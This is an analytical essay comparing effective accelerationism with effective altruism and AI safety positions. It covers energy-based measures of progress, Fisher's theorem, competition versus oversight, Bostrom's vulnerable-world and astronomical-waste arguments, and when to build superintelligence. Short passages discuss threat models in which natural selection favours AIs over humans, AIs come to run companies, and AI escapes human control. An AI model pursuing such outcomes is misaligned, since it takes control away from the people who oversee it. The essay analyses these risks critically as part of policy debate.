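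The LessWrong critique objects that someone thrown out of an airplane can't choose whether to fall. If civilization had to accelerate in the same way, nobody would need a movement to encourage it, and if people can choose to slow down, nature's supposed preference can't be that strong. Verdon had just conceded that his principle was only "a statistical statement about the future". People who slow down AI also don't break any law of thermodynamics, since they still produce entropy when they breathe, as accelerationists do.

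Verdon also made a more practical argument, telling Fridman that the options were "to grow or die" and that people who refused to join the acceleration would be left behind. This gives anyone who wants their society to survive a reason to pursue growth. But it makes growth only a means to survival, and AI safety researchers deny that building powerful AI as fast as possible is a safe way to survive.

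A defender of e/acc might add that cultures that value growth will outlast those that don't, so people's values will eventually agree with e/acc. That may be true, but a prediction about what people will value doesn't show that they will be right to value it. If warlike tribes had wiped out all the peaceful ones, everyone alive might admire conquest, but conquest would still have been wrong.

Effective altruists also need a premise about what is good, and no experiment could prove that well-being matters. But William MacAskill states the premise openly and calls it tentative, whereas Jezos and bayeslord present theirs as a finding from physics.

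### Measuring a civilization in watts

Supporters of e/acc often say that humanity should climb the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilizations by how much energy they use. As Verdon explained it to Fridman, a Type I civilization produces as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, a Type II civilization harnesses the sun's entire output, and a Type III civilization does the same for a galaxy.

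The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the three types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, or 2 × 10¹³. The base-10 logarithm of that is about 13.3, so K ≈ (13.3 − 6) / 10 = 0.73.

Because the scale is logarithmic, each further tenth of a point requires ten times as much power. Sagan put Type I at 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times what people use now. Verdon's definition requires more power, since the sunlight reaching the Earth is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 1.12 on Sagan's scale.

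K doesn't depend on what the power is used for. If governments built electric heaters in an empty part of the Sahara and ran them continuously, using another 20 trillion watts, P would double and K would rise to 0.76, but nobody would be better off. If every household replaced its old light bulbs with LEDs, K would fall slightly, even though people would have just as much light.

Energy can be gamed, at least in the sense in which Verdon thought pleasure could be. His complaint about wireheading was that people could really increase their pleasure without achieving what matters, not that they would lie about it. The heaters in the Sahara likewise increase energy use without achieving what matters. Verdon is right that energy is hard to fake, since no government can redefine the watt and a power station's output is easy to check, but this doesn't prevent that kind of gaming.

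Energy use is a reasonable rough guide to progress when nobody is trying to increase it for its own sake. People have to pay for energy, so they mostly use it for things they want, and over the past two centuries the societies that used more of it usually became richer and healthier. It becomes a less reliable guide once people make it the goal, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The LessWrong critic compares judging a civilization by its entropy to judging a great chef's meal by how much excrement it turns into.

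A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?*, suspects that a committed accelerationist would turn this criticism around too, by saying that entropy was the true goal all along and that humanity strayed from it by developing desires for love, friendship and survival. This would invert AI safety researchers' worry that machines will develop goals their makers never intended, because here humans are the ones whose goals went wrong. But this is a critic's guess at what an accelerationist might say, and Verdon himself told Fridman that he wanted humanity to flourish.

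### Where the two goals lead to different choices

Effective altruists and accelerationists can often support the same things. A cheap, safe power station in a poor country raises both well-being and energy use. The difference between their goals is easier to see when one of these increases without the other, or at the other's expense.

Verdon used wireheading as an example against EA. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good would have to approve of it if the pleasure lasted. If it led to early death, as Verdon expected, a hedonist who added up pleasure over a whole lifetime would object too. But some philosophers hold that a life goes well when people get what they want, and others that it goes well when it contains things like friendship and knowledge. One commenter on the LessWrong critique thinks Leonardo da Vinci would refuse a harmless drug that gave him more enjoyment but stopped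 him from working. An effective altruist who held either of these other views of well-being could say he was right to refuse.

Maximizing energy doesn't rule out wireheading either. Verdon objected to wireheading because the people involved would stop being productive. But suppose machines did all the work, and keeping a trillion people in permanent bliss used as much power as a small star produces. Someone who judged civilizations only by energy would have to call this enormous progress.

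Waste heat is a harder case for e/acc than for EA. An effective altruist would consider the heaters in the Sahara pointless at best, and harmful on a larger scale. If nuclear reactors on Earth produced the 10¹⁶ watts that Sagan's Type I requires, they would release about 20 watts of heat for every square meter of the planet's surface, roughly five times the extra heating from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. A welfarist would object to the harm this did to people, while a strict energy maximizer would object only if the damage reduced later energy use.

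Self-copying machines that spread across the galaxy and used the power of every star would reach about 3 on Sagan's scale, even if none of them had ever felt anything. A welfarist would see no value in this civilization, because nobody in it would have a life that could go well or badly.

In July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord wrote that there was no need to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, which think without being conscious, because conscious intelligences would have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage over them. They gave no evidence for this claim, which depends on their supposition that consciousness comes automatically with enough intelligence. If having experiences uses energy without improving decisions, the zombies would have the advantage. England, whose theory they were building on, avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded, according to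 a profile in Nautilus.

They seem to have valued consciousness for itself and expected growth to take care of it. If they had cared only about energy, a galaxy full of efficient zombies would have been a success, and they wouldn't have needed to argue that it was unlikely. Swarthy's first statement of e/acc had made preserving consciousness humanity's overarching goal, and Verdon spoke to Fridman of "the preciousness of consciousness in our universe".

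The founders were much less attached to human bodies. According to the notes, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. Jezos called himself a post-humanist. The founders compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth was the center of the universe. They also argued that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared evolving into something else. That is true, but a welfarist would also care what happened to those who were replaced.

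Verdon sounded gentler in 2023. He told Fridman that people would most likely augment themselves with AI, and that they would coexist with AI that had no connection to biology. He also expected the market to make AI useful to people, much as people had turned wolves into dogs.

Effective altruists don't have to favor biological life either. MacAskill's formal condition for impartiality matches individuals by how well off they are, so it would also apply to digital minds, if such minds can be well or badly off. A longtermist and an accelerationist might therefore both welcome successors made of silicon. But the longtermist would first want to know whether these successors were conscious and had good lives, while the founders of e/acc were content to let natural selection settle whether they were conscious.

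Suppose a civilization has ten million people who live long, satisfying lives, use 10,000 watts each (about four times today's average) and have no wish to expand. It would use 10¹¹ watts in total, which gives K = 0.5. A miserable empire using 10¹⁶ watts would reach K = 1. Anyone who went by energy alone would have to prefer the empire, while nearly every effective altruist would choose the small civilization.

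If the empire were happy too, effective altruists might disagree among themselves, since MacAskill's definition leaves such comparisons open. Those who want the largest total well-being would choose the empire, as Verdon would, and his reason was close to theirs. He told Fridman that a larger civilization could support more people, and that we had a responsibility to those future humans to make it happen. Many longtermists would fully agree with this argument, which is about people rather than energy.

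### How much the two arguments have in common

Verdon's description of EA fits some of its members. Many effective altruists lean toward utilitarianism, and some utilitarians believe that pleasure is all that matters. Effective altruists also do a lot of counting, and some work on the welfare of shrimp. Verdon called that work unproductive, but its purpose is to reduce the suffering of shrimp, if they can suffer. He was also answering a leading question, since Fridman had just described EA as an attempt to minimize suffering and added that any optimization can go wrong.

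But this is an unfair account of the whole movement. MacAskill's tentative welfarism leaves open what well-being consists of. Effective altruists also pay a good deal of attention to moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one doesn't know which moral view is correct. Someone who is 60 percent sure that only pleasure matters, and 40 percent sure that freedom and achievement matter too, would have good reason not to fill the universe with wireheads, because the mistake might be impossible to undo if the second view turned out to be right.

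Verdon's doubts were mostly about forecasts, and he was fairly confident about the goal. He told Fridman that the future was too chaotic for anyone to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, though he also invited skepticism about his own ideas. Many effective altruists working on AI take roughly the opposite approach. They will estimate the probability of a disaster but hesitate to say exactly what an ideal future would contain.

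In Verdon's 2023 version, the arguments for EA and e/acc have the same form. Each movement picks something to increase, cares about it wherever and whenever it occurs, and looks for the actions that increase it most. Replacing well-being with energy turns the argument for EA into an argument for e/acc, which is what a structural inversion requires. Émile Torres uses such parallels as evidence that the two movements share an ideology.

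In the July 2022 derivation, Jezos and bayeslord started from a theory about what was likely to happen and concluded that it was good, whereas effective altruists start from a view about what is good and look for evidence about how to bring it about. The inversion is therefore mostly something Verdon saw or added afterward.

Even his later version keeps more of the concern for welfare than it seems to. When he explained to Fridman why civilization should use more energy, he talked about human flourishing, future generations and the preciousness of consciousness. An effective altruist could accept all three as reasons and still ask whether building AI as fast as possible serves them well.

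## Competition instead of oversight

The founders of e/acc trust competition to guide civilization, and they accuse effective altruists of wanting experts to plan the future from above. Guillaume Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that e/acc, like capitalism, assumes everyone will act in their own interest, so rivals must keep one another in check "at all times, at all scales." He called this an adversarial equilibrium.

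"Emergent altruism" is a reasonable name for the good that e/acc expects from competition. Effective altruists try to help others on purpose, while e/acc's founders admire an economy in which people mostly try to help themselves and others benefit as a side effect, as when a baker feeds a town to earn a living. In the 2023 Twitter Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, Beff Jezos described competition and capitalism as "a net emergent good." E/acc therefore reverses EA's view of motives but shares its hope that other people will be better off.

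Marc Andreessen described the other side much more harshly that night. He imagined a "priestly class of intellectuals" in San Francisco or Oxford who would work out the best path for civilization and use state power to impose it, and he compared them to communists. This is a poor description of most effective altruists, since someone who spends a tenth of her income on bednets isn't imposing anything. It better fits AI safety advocates who want governments to restrict or pause AI development, though they don't necessarily want to plan anything else.

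### The case against steering from above

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord argue that planners can't know enough to control a society. Information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and the people at the top rely on models far simpler than the society itself. Even a government that watched everyone would have to make sense of what it saw. The founders add that if someone corrupts the people at the top, everything below them suffers.

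Verdon wanted control over AI to be spread out, and he explained why with an analogy from quantum computing. Engineers protect fragile quantum information by spreading it over many parts of a machine, so that damage to one part doesn't destroy it. As an example of the danger of concentrated control, he cited OpenAI, where a few board members had recently nearly brought down the company.

Verdon opposed a single center of control over everything, but he didn't object to hierarchy as such. He told Fridman that a company of 10,000 people who all reported directly to one chief executive would work badly, even if the executive were an AI. In a normal company, employees deal with daily problems, managers check in weekly, and executives take a longer view. The July 2022 notes extend the argument against central control to government, describing an archipelago of "network states" that compete for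 members and capital until several good ways of running a society emerge.

Jezos's favorite example was COVID-19. He said China had relied on one national policy, while American states tried different ones and found a good compromise much faster. He was judging the policies largely by their economic cost, and over a million Americans died of the disease. But he had a point that states can learn from one another. If one state closes its schools for too long, its neighbors get useful evidence, and it can still reopen the schools.

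### What Fisher's theorem shows

The founders also cite a mathematical result in favor of competition. The biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. In Fisher's wording, which Baez quotes in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, fitness increases at a rate equal to its "genetic variance". Fitness here means success in surviving and reproducing, and variance measures how much it differs between individuals. For separate generations, the formula is:

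increase in mean fitness due to selection = variance in fitness / mean fitness

Suppose half a population has a fitness of 1.0, meaning one descendant each on average, and the other half has a fitness of 1.2. The mean is 1.1, and everyone is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1², or 0.01. In one generation, the mean rises by the variance divided by the mean, which is about 0.009, taking it from 1.100 to 1.109. It rises because the fitter half leaves more descendants, who make up about 55 percent of the next generation.

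If the two halves had fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.4 instead, the mean would still start at 1.1 but rise to 1.182, an increase nine times as large. This is why Jezos said that "if you want to go fast you have to embrace variance" and accused "decels", his word for people who want to slow technology down, of killing variance. He applied the theorem to companies, cultures and products as well as organisms. The arithmetic carries over. If two companies start at the same size, and one stays that size while the other grows 20 percent a year, their average growth factor, weighted by size, also rises from 1.100 to 1.109 after a year.

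But the theorem applies only if descendants inherit the differences in fitness. In a sexual species, only the "additive" part of the genetic variance counts, which is roughly the part that comes from summing the effects of separate genes. Selection also uses up variety. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that, without mutation, mean fitness rises only until the fittest of the original types has taken over. In the first example, mean fitness would stop rising at 1.2.

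The founders are therefore right that a population needs fresh variety to keep adapting. However, in the model from *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020), new mutations lower mean fitness by scattering a population around its best state. They also help it keep up when that state is moving. An accelerationist could reasonably reply that technology is moving the best state very fast, but the theorem can't establish this claim about the modern world.

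The theorem also covers only part of what happens to fitness. Price (1972) divided the change in mean fitness into an effect of natural selection and an effect of changes in the environment, and pointed out that Fisher's result concerns only the former. Fisher knew this. As Grafen explains, he gave a fuller formula ten pages later:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

M is mean fitness, W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which a worsening environment lowers fitness, and M/C, where C is a constant, allows for crowding. If D is larger than W, mean fitness can fall even while selection works as the theorem describes.

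Sometimes selection makes the environment worse. *The purpose of adaptation* gives an example in which each individual does better by being selfish, so selfishness spreads, but everyone then lives among more selfish neighbors and average fitness falls. According to *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, the geneticist Sewall Wright recognized that selection can lower average fitness when a type's success depends on how common it is.

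The same thing could happen to AI companies. Suppose that careless companies save money on testing, but each accident makes customers trust the whole industry less. If p is the share of careless companies, let careful ones grow by a factor of 1.2 − 0.4p each year and careless ones by 1.3 − 0.4p. The careless companies always do better than the careful ones, so they take over. Average growth falls from 1.2, when everyone is careful, to 0.9, when nobody is, and the industry shrinks. (These numbers are invented, and a real market might well reward care.)

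Even when mean fitness rises, this isn't necessarily good. *Host–parasite coevolution* finds that the theorem holds for parasites as well as their hosts, and it isn't good when a malaria parasite becomes fitter. A company's "fitness" is its growth, which may come from curing a disease or from selling addictive gambling apps.

Whether competition will make AI safer depends on whether safer AI does better in the market. Fisher's theorem is a special case of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of any trait. Selection raises that average if the trait is positively correlated with fitness and lowers it if the correlation is negative. More variance speeds up this change without altering its direction.

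Verdon thought competition was pushing AI toward safety. He told Fridman that customers don't want unreliable products, and that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does. Fridman read him four proposals from a group of worried researchers: independent audits, a third of AI research budgets spent on safety, required safeguards for dangerous systems, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon called the one-third share arbitrary, but he expected private auditors to appear even if audits weren't required, because customers would want proof of reliability.

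This is a sensible answer for ordinary failures, though it relies on courts to enforce liability. It works less well for enormous ones. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so it has no greater financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one. Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

### When a failure is final

Businesses in a market learn from each other's failures. If a restaurant poisons its customers, it closes, and other restaurants become more careful. One segment of Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, in which the founders appeared, is titled "Effective accelerationism is anti-fragile", meaning that it benefits from shocks. But the restaurant trade benefits from a failure only because the other restaurants survive. Jezos admitted that more variance brings "more potential for downside" as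 well as more potential for upside, and if the downside were extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

Having many developers can also make such a failure more likely. If 100 independent developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. With 10 developers it would be about 1 percent, and with 1,000 about 63 percent. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real probabilities.

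Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if enough people can each take an action on their own, someone almost certainly will, and that person need not be malicious. If 100 well-meaning people each judge whether a technology is safe to release, the most optimistic of them will decide for everyone.

The calculated total risk would be closer to 0.1 percent if the developers all used the same method and would all fail together. A single developer might also be more dangerous than any of the hundred. If a monopoly on AI had a 10 percent chance of leading to permanent tyranny, the hundred competitors would be slightly safer. Verdon raised this kind of concern when he told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks was the concentration of AI "in the hands of the very few."

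The e/acc reply to the calculation is that many good AIs could contain a bad one. Verdon wanted AI systems to stay nearly equal in capability, with open-source models close behind those of the leading companies. Bayeslord had made a similar argument in the Twitter Space, calling it "alpha dissipation". In finance, alpha is an investor's return above the market's. Bayeslord thought that if only a few companies had powerful AI and everyone else's defenses stayed weak, a criminal who built such a system could gain a huge advantage. If everyone had powerful AI, they could upgrade their defenses together and the advantage would disappear.

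If the other AIs stopped nine catastrophes out of ten, each of the 100 developers would carry a risk of 0.01 percent, and the total would fall from 9.5 percent to about 1 percent. With 1,000 developers, however, the total would return to 9.5 percent. To keep it from rising, the defenses would have to improve as the number of developers grew.

The reply also assumes that nobody gets too far ahead. Verdon doubted that AI would suddenly leap beyond everyone's control, because it would still need slow and costly experiments to learn how to manipulate matter. Even among equals, defense has to be affordable and fast enough. An AI that can find a security flaw can often help fix it, but a hundred friendly AIs might not be able to stop an engineered virus that was already spreading. The friendly AIs would also have to be reliably friendly. If companies trained them all in much the same way, the rest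 might share the flaw that made one dangerous.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper had left bayeslord afraid of worldwide surveillance. In it, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't uninvent things.

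Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could build one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Only a tiny share of people would want to destroy a city, but in a population of billions that is enough people to destroy a great many.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, our current one, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, including in a few cases a wish to destroy. Bostrom defines devastation as something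 at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

Besides terrorism, Bostrom considered technologies that might tempt states to strike first and others that might do a little harm each time millions of people used them. In a note, he applied the idea to AI. The leading developer in a race might have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Verdon relied on competition to keep AI developers in check, but in this case competition makes them dangerous.

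Bostrom concludes that protection against such vulnerabilities in general would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show what intensive surveillance might look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global economic output.

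In the Twitter Space, bayeslord summarized the paper as recommending "a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government." He warned that he was "super paraphrasing", and his summary leaves out the paper's condition that the hypothesis be true. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says surveillance could protect despots and make people afraid to be different, and that a bad world government might never lose power. He does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers overall.

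Still, bayeslord had reasons to be alarmed by Bostrom's other arguments, though these are conditional too. Bostrom argues that the world might get only days of warning about a black ball, so people might need to build the surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and says the risk might be worth accepting. He also says that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused the necessary surveillance would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists.

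In December 2023, Verdon told Fridman that "proponents of AI safety" had proposed a global panopticon. This presented a conditional argument by one philosopher, Bostrom, as the policy of a whole movement. It also left out that Bostrom rejected a general halt to technology because he thought a halt would itself be an existential catastrophe. He considered policing and global governance partly as a way to let research continue safely.

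### What the safety side can answer

Verdon's more general objection to oversight was that regulators who had achieved 99.99 percent safety would always demand more power to reach 99.999. But people routinely accept less than perfect safety. Airlines could make flying slightly safer by canceling every flight in light rain, and regulators don't require this. Verdon's worry is stronger for extinction, because even a small reduction in that risk could seem to justify almost any sacrifice.

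Oversight can also be much narrower than a panopticon. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and closer monitoring of companies that make DNA to order. Governments could inspect the companies that train the most powerful AI models without watching everyone else. Such narrow oversight would be harder if anyone could download an equally powerful model and run it at home, which is roughly what e/acc's founders hoped for.

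Fridman raised another safety argument from the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who agrees with e/acc that AI development resembles evolution but thinks natural selection will favor AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon answered with his comparison to the taming of wolves, since people choose which AIs to run. This is a good answer as long as people do the choosing. If AIs increasingly ran companies and decided which other AIs to buy, being useful to people might matter less for an AI's survival.

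### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears both anarchy and tyranny. He calls his position d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralization, democracy and differential. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024), he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he wants to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack, because he thinks free societies do better where they are hard to conquer. Mountains protected Switzerland, while people on the Mongolian steppes had to "conquer or be conquered", which he thinks encourages oppressive government.

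Buterin's clearest example is someone releasing a virus that spreads very easily and kills 45 percent of those it infects. Today it would reach every major city before anyone noticed. In the world he wants, people would detect it early by testing sewage and spotting reports of illness on social media, and filters and ultraviolet light would already be cleaning indoor air. He thinks many such measures would need no authoritarianism and at most about $5 billion of public money. He would also like homes and villages to have their own power and food, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains.

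Much of this is close to what Bostrom calls differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. His examples include air filters and better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Bostrom and Buterin differ more about what to do if this isn't enough. Bostrom warns that for some technologies protection may always be much harder than destruction, so he turns to policing and global governance. Buterin thinks people would fight to control such powerful institutions and use them for their own ends.

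A d/acc supporter can agree with e/acc about the danger of concentrated power and with AI safety advocates about the danger of some technologies. But d/acc is more convincing about viruses than about advanced AI. An air filter works regardless of who made the virus, while it is much less clear what would protect people from a machine that plans better than they do.

### Trust in markets

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, economists who reject growth as a goal, find e/acc's "blind faith in markets" even more worrying than its faith in technology. They write that accelerationists want an 18th-century economic system to manage 21st-century technology. In their view, competition, profit and speed pull AI developers away from safety, so an economy that pursues endless growth is likely to produce AI that does the same. They propose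 treating AI as a commons, capping its use of resources and preferring tools to AIs that act on their own.

The age of free-market capitalism is a weak argument against it, since courts and elections are old too. O'Neill and colleagues make a stronger argument about incentives. A buyer and a seller can both profit from a risky AI system while strangers bear most of the risk, and competition doesn't correct this unless the law makes someone pay. But e/acc's founders would object to their remedy, as they do to all planning, because whoever set the caps and enforced them worldwide could make mistakes or abuse that power.

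### How deep the disagreement goes

Wiblin told Buterin that the dispute is narrow. Nearly everyone involved wants good technologies to arrive eventually, and they disagree mainly about whether some must come first to make others safe. Wiblin most feared AI that escapes human control, but he ranked AI-enabled totalitarianism not far behind. Verdon said that he would probably support AI safety work if nobody else were doing it.

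Buterin replied that if he had to argue that the dispute is deep, he would say that a real pause would probably require something like a global government. Building an AI just short of the forbidden level could earn trillions of dollars, so whoever enforced the ban would need great power, which they might later use to stop other technologies, such as genetic changes that make people more intelligent. He added that people who could accept their own government as a world dictator might feel differently if the government were chosen at random.

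An accelerationist and a safety advocate who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent could still disagree about a pause, because one might expect a global authority to become a tyranny and the other might expect it to stay within its limits. This is a disagreement about what such an authority would do, so evidence could in principle bring them closer. For example, it might help to look at how well inspectors have controlled nuclear materials, or how often governments have given up emergency powers.

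Evidence about the results of competition would not persuade an accelerationist who thought that whatever wins a fair competition is good because it won. The July 2022 notes sometimes come close to this view when they refer to "having faith" in the process of adaptation. But Verdon usually defended competition by its results for people, such as safer products and protection from tyranny, which a safety advocate could check.

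## Delay instead of extinction as the main danger

Guillaume Verdon agrees with AI safety advocates that civilization could end badly, but he thinks the likely cause is going too slowly. Émile Torres's Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes him as writing that "deceleration is the real killer" and that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth." On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called fear "the civilization killer." In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale presented e/acc as a counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements." The physicist Steve Hsu gave part of another interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, the same title as Lonsdale's.

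In 2022, the founders of e/acc warned against slowing progress, but Marc Andreessen went much further in his manifesto of October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023) and that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI whose development was prevented could have averted them.

Some longtermists also fear stagnation. Torres quotes William MacAskill's warning that it "could increase the risks of extinction and permanent collapse." A civilization stuck at today's level would still have nuclear weapons, and might use them before it invented better protection. MacAskill even suggests that AGI could take over research if the population shrinks. He and Verdon can therefore agree that stagnation is dangerous while disagreeing about how dangerous AGI is.

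### How likely Verdon and Andreessen think a catastrophe is

According to Torres, Verdon has said that an existential catastrophe from AGI has a "zero or near zero probability." But when Fridman asked for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI eventually kills all or most people, Verdon said he didn't have one because the world is too chaotic for such estimates. These statements are hard to reconcile, because saying that a probability is near zero requires estimating it.

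He soon dropped his agnosticism in that interview, too, saying that tyranny by the few people who control AI was much more likely than disasters he compared to the *Terminator* films. He also said that when he asks "doomers" to go through their scenario step by step, he very often finds a step that is unphysical or highly unlikely.

Estimating the risk step by step is a good test, but the result may not be reassuring. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is still about 3 percent.

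Andreessen is more definite. Torres quotes him as bringing "the good news" that AI won't destroy the world and may save it. If he is right, slowing AI down to protect humanity does harm and brings no benefit. Whether to slow it down is a harder choice if AI could either save a great many people or kill everyone.

### The two halves of "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) worked out a case for hurrying almost twenty years before e/acc existed, and then explained why he rejected it. He imagined a civilization that had settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. At roughly a century per life, each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

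Bostrom's figure is much higher if people could live as computer simulations. He assumes that machines around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. On these assumptions the loss is about 10²⁹ lives per second. He concluded that speeding up technology seems to do more for total value than practically anything else, which is consistent with e/acc views.

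But Bostrom then pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Extinction would prevent settlement altogether. He calculated that for utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The derivation is short. Let T be the number of years for which the civilization could flourish, p the chance that it ever gets started, and v the value of each year. Without a delay, the expected value is pvT. If a delay of d years raises the chance of success by Δ, the expected value becomes (p + Δ)v(T − d). The two are equal when

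d = TΔ / (p + Δ)

If T is a billion years, raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent justifies a delay of up to 10 million years. Raising it from 50 to 51 percent justifies up to about 19.6 million, because people lose less by waiting for something less likely to happen.

The value v cancels out, so the result is the same whether the supercluster would hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸. It depends on the billion-year horizon, over which a one-year delay breaks even if it raises the chance of success by about one in a billion.

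An accelerationist can reply that delay might lower the chance of success. Suppose that wars and plagues have a 0.1 percent chance per century of wiping out humanity, and that advanced AI would remove this danger. Each year of delay would then add a one-in-100,000 risk of extinction, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion loss from the delay itself. A longtermist should therefore worry much more about humanity dying out during the delay than about the stars' energy going unused.

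### The same calculation for people now alive

Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths doesn't depend on humanity settling other galaxies. It appeals to people who hold a person-affecting view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist regardless of what we choose. On this view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, and extinction is bad because of what it does to people who are alive.

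About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. If AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a pause that delayed it by a year would lead to 60 million deaths. Each percentage point of risk that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If every death is equally bad, the pause would therefore have to reduce that risk by 0.75 percentage points to make up for the delay. This is 7.5 million times the reduction that a longtermist would require.

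Those assumptions are generous to AI. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths in its first year, because new drugs need trials and factories, the break-even reduction would be 0.075 percentage points. Many of the people who die are old, and if AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from everyone, the break-even reduction would be about 0.19 points. If AI had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a fifth of the people who died during the pause would have died anyway, which lowers the original estimate from 0.75 points to 0.6.

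What governments pause also matters. A second article in Fortune asked whether anyone is seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Governments could stop companies from training more powerful general models and still let hospitals use AI to read scans. An accelerationist might answer that the more powerful models would lead to cures that existing ones can't. That may be true, but then the pause would sacrifice only the lives those models would have saved.

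### Bostrom's models of 2026

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what would be best for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

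He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

1,400 × (1 − x) > 40

which is true if x is below about 97 percent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

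This compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long people should wait if researchers can make AI safer in the meantime. The table gives some of his results. A yearly fall of 10 percent means a risk of 20 percent drops to 18 percent in the first year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
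| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

If waiting doesn't make AI any safer, launching immediately is the best choice in the model even at an 80 percent risk of extinction, since people would otherwise die of other causes. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace.

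The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year 3 percent less than the year before, most of those 1,400 years count for very little. This changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching when the initial risk is 50 percent and there is no safety progress.

Bostrom's basic model probably overstates the cost of waiting. His formula for the best delay, in years, is

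t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, because people have 40 years left on average. But most people are far from old age, and only about 0.75 percent of them actually die each year. When the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, putting 0.75 percent into the formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. (This goes a little too far, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.)

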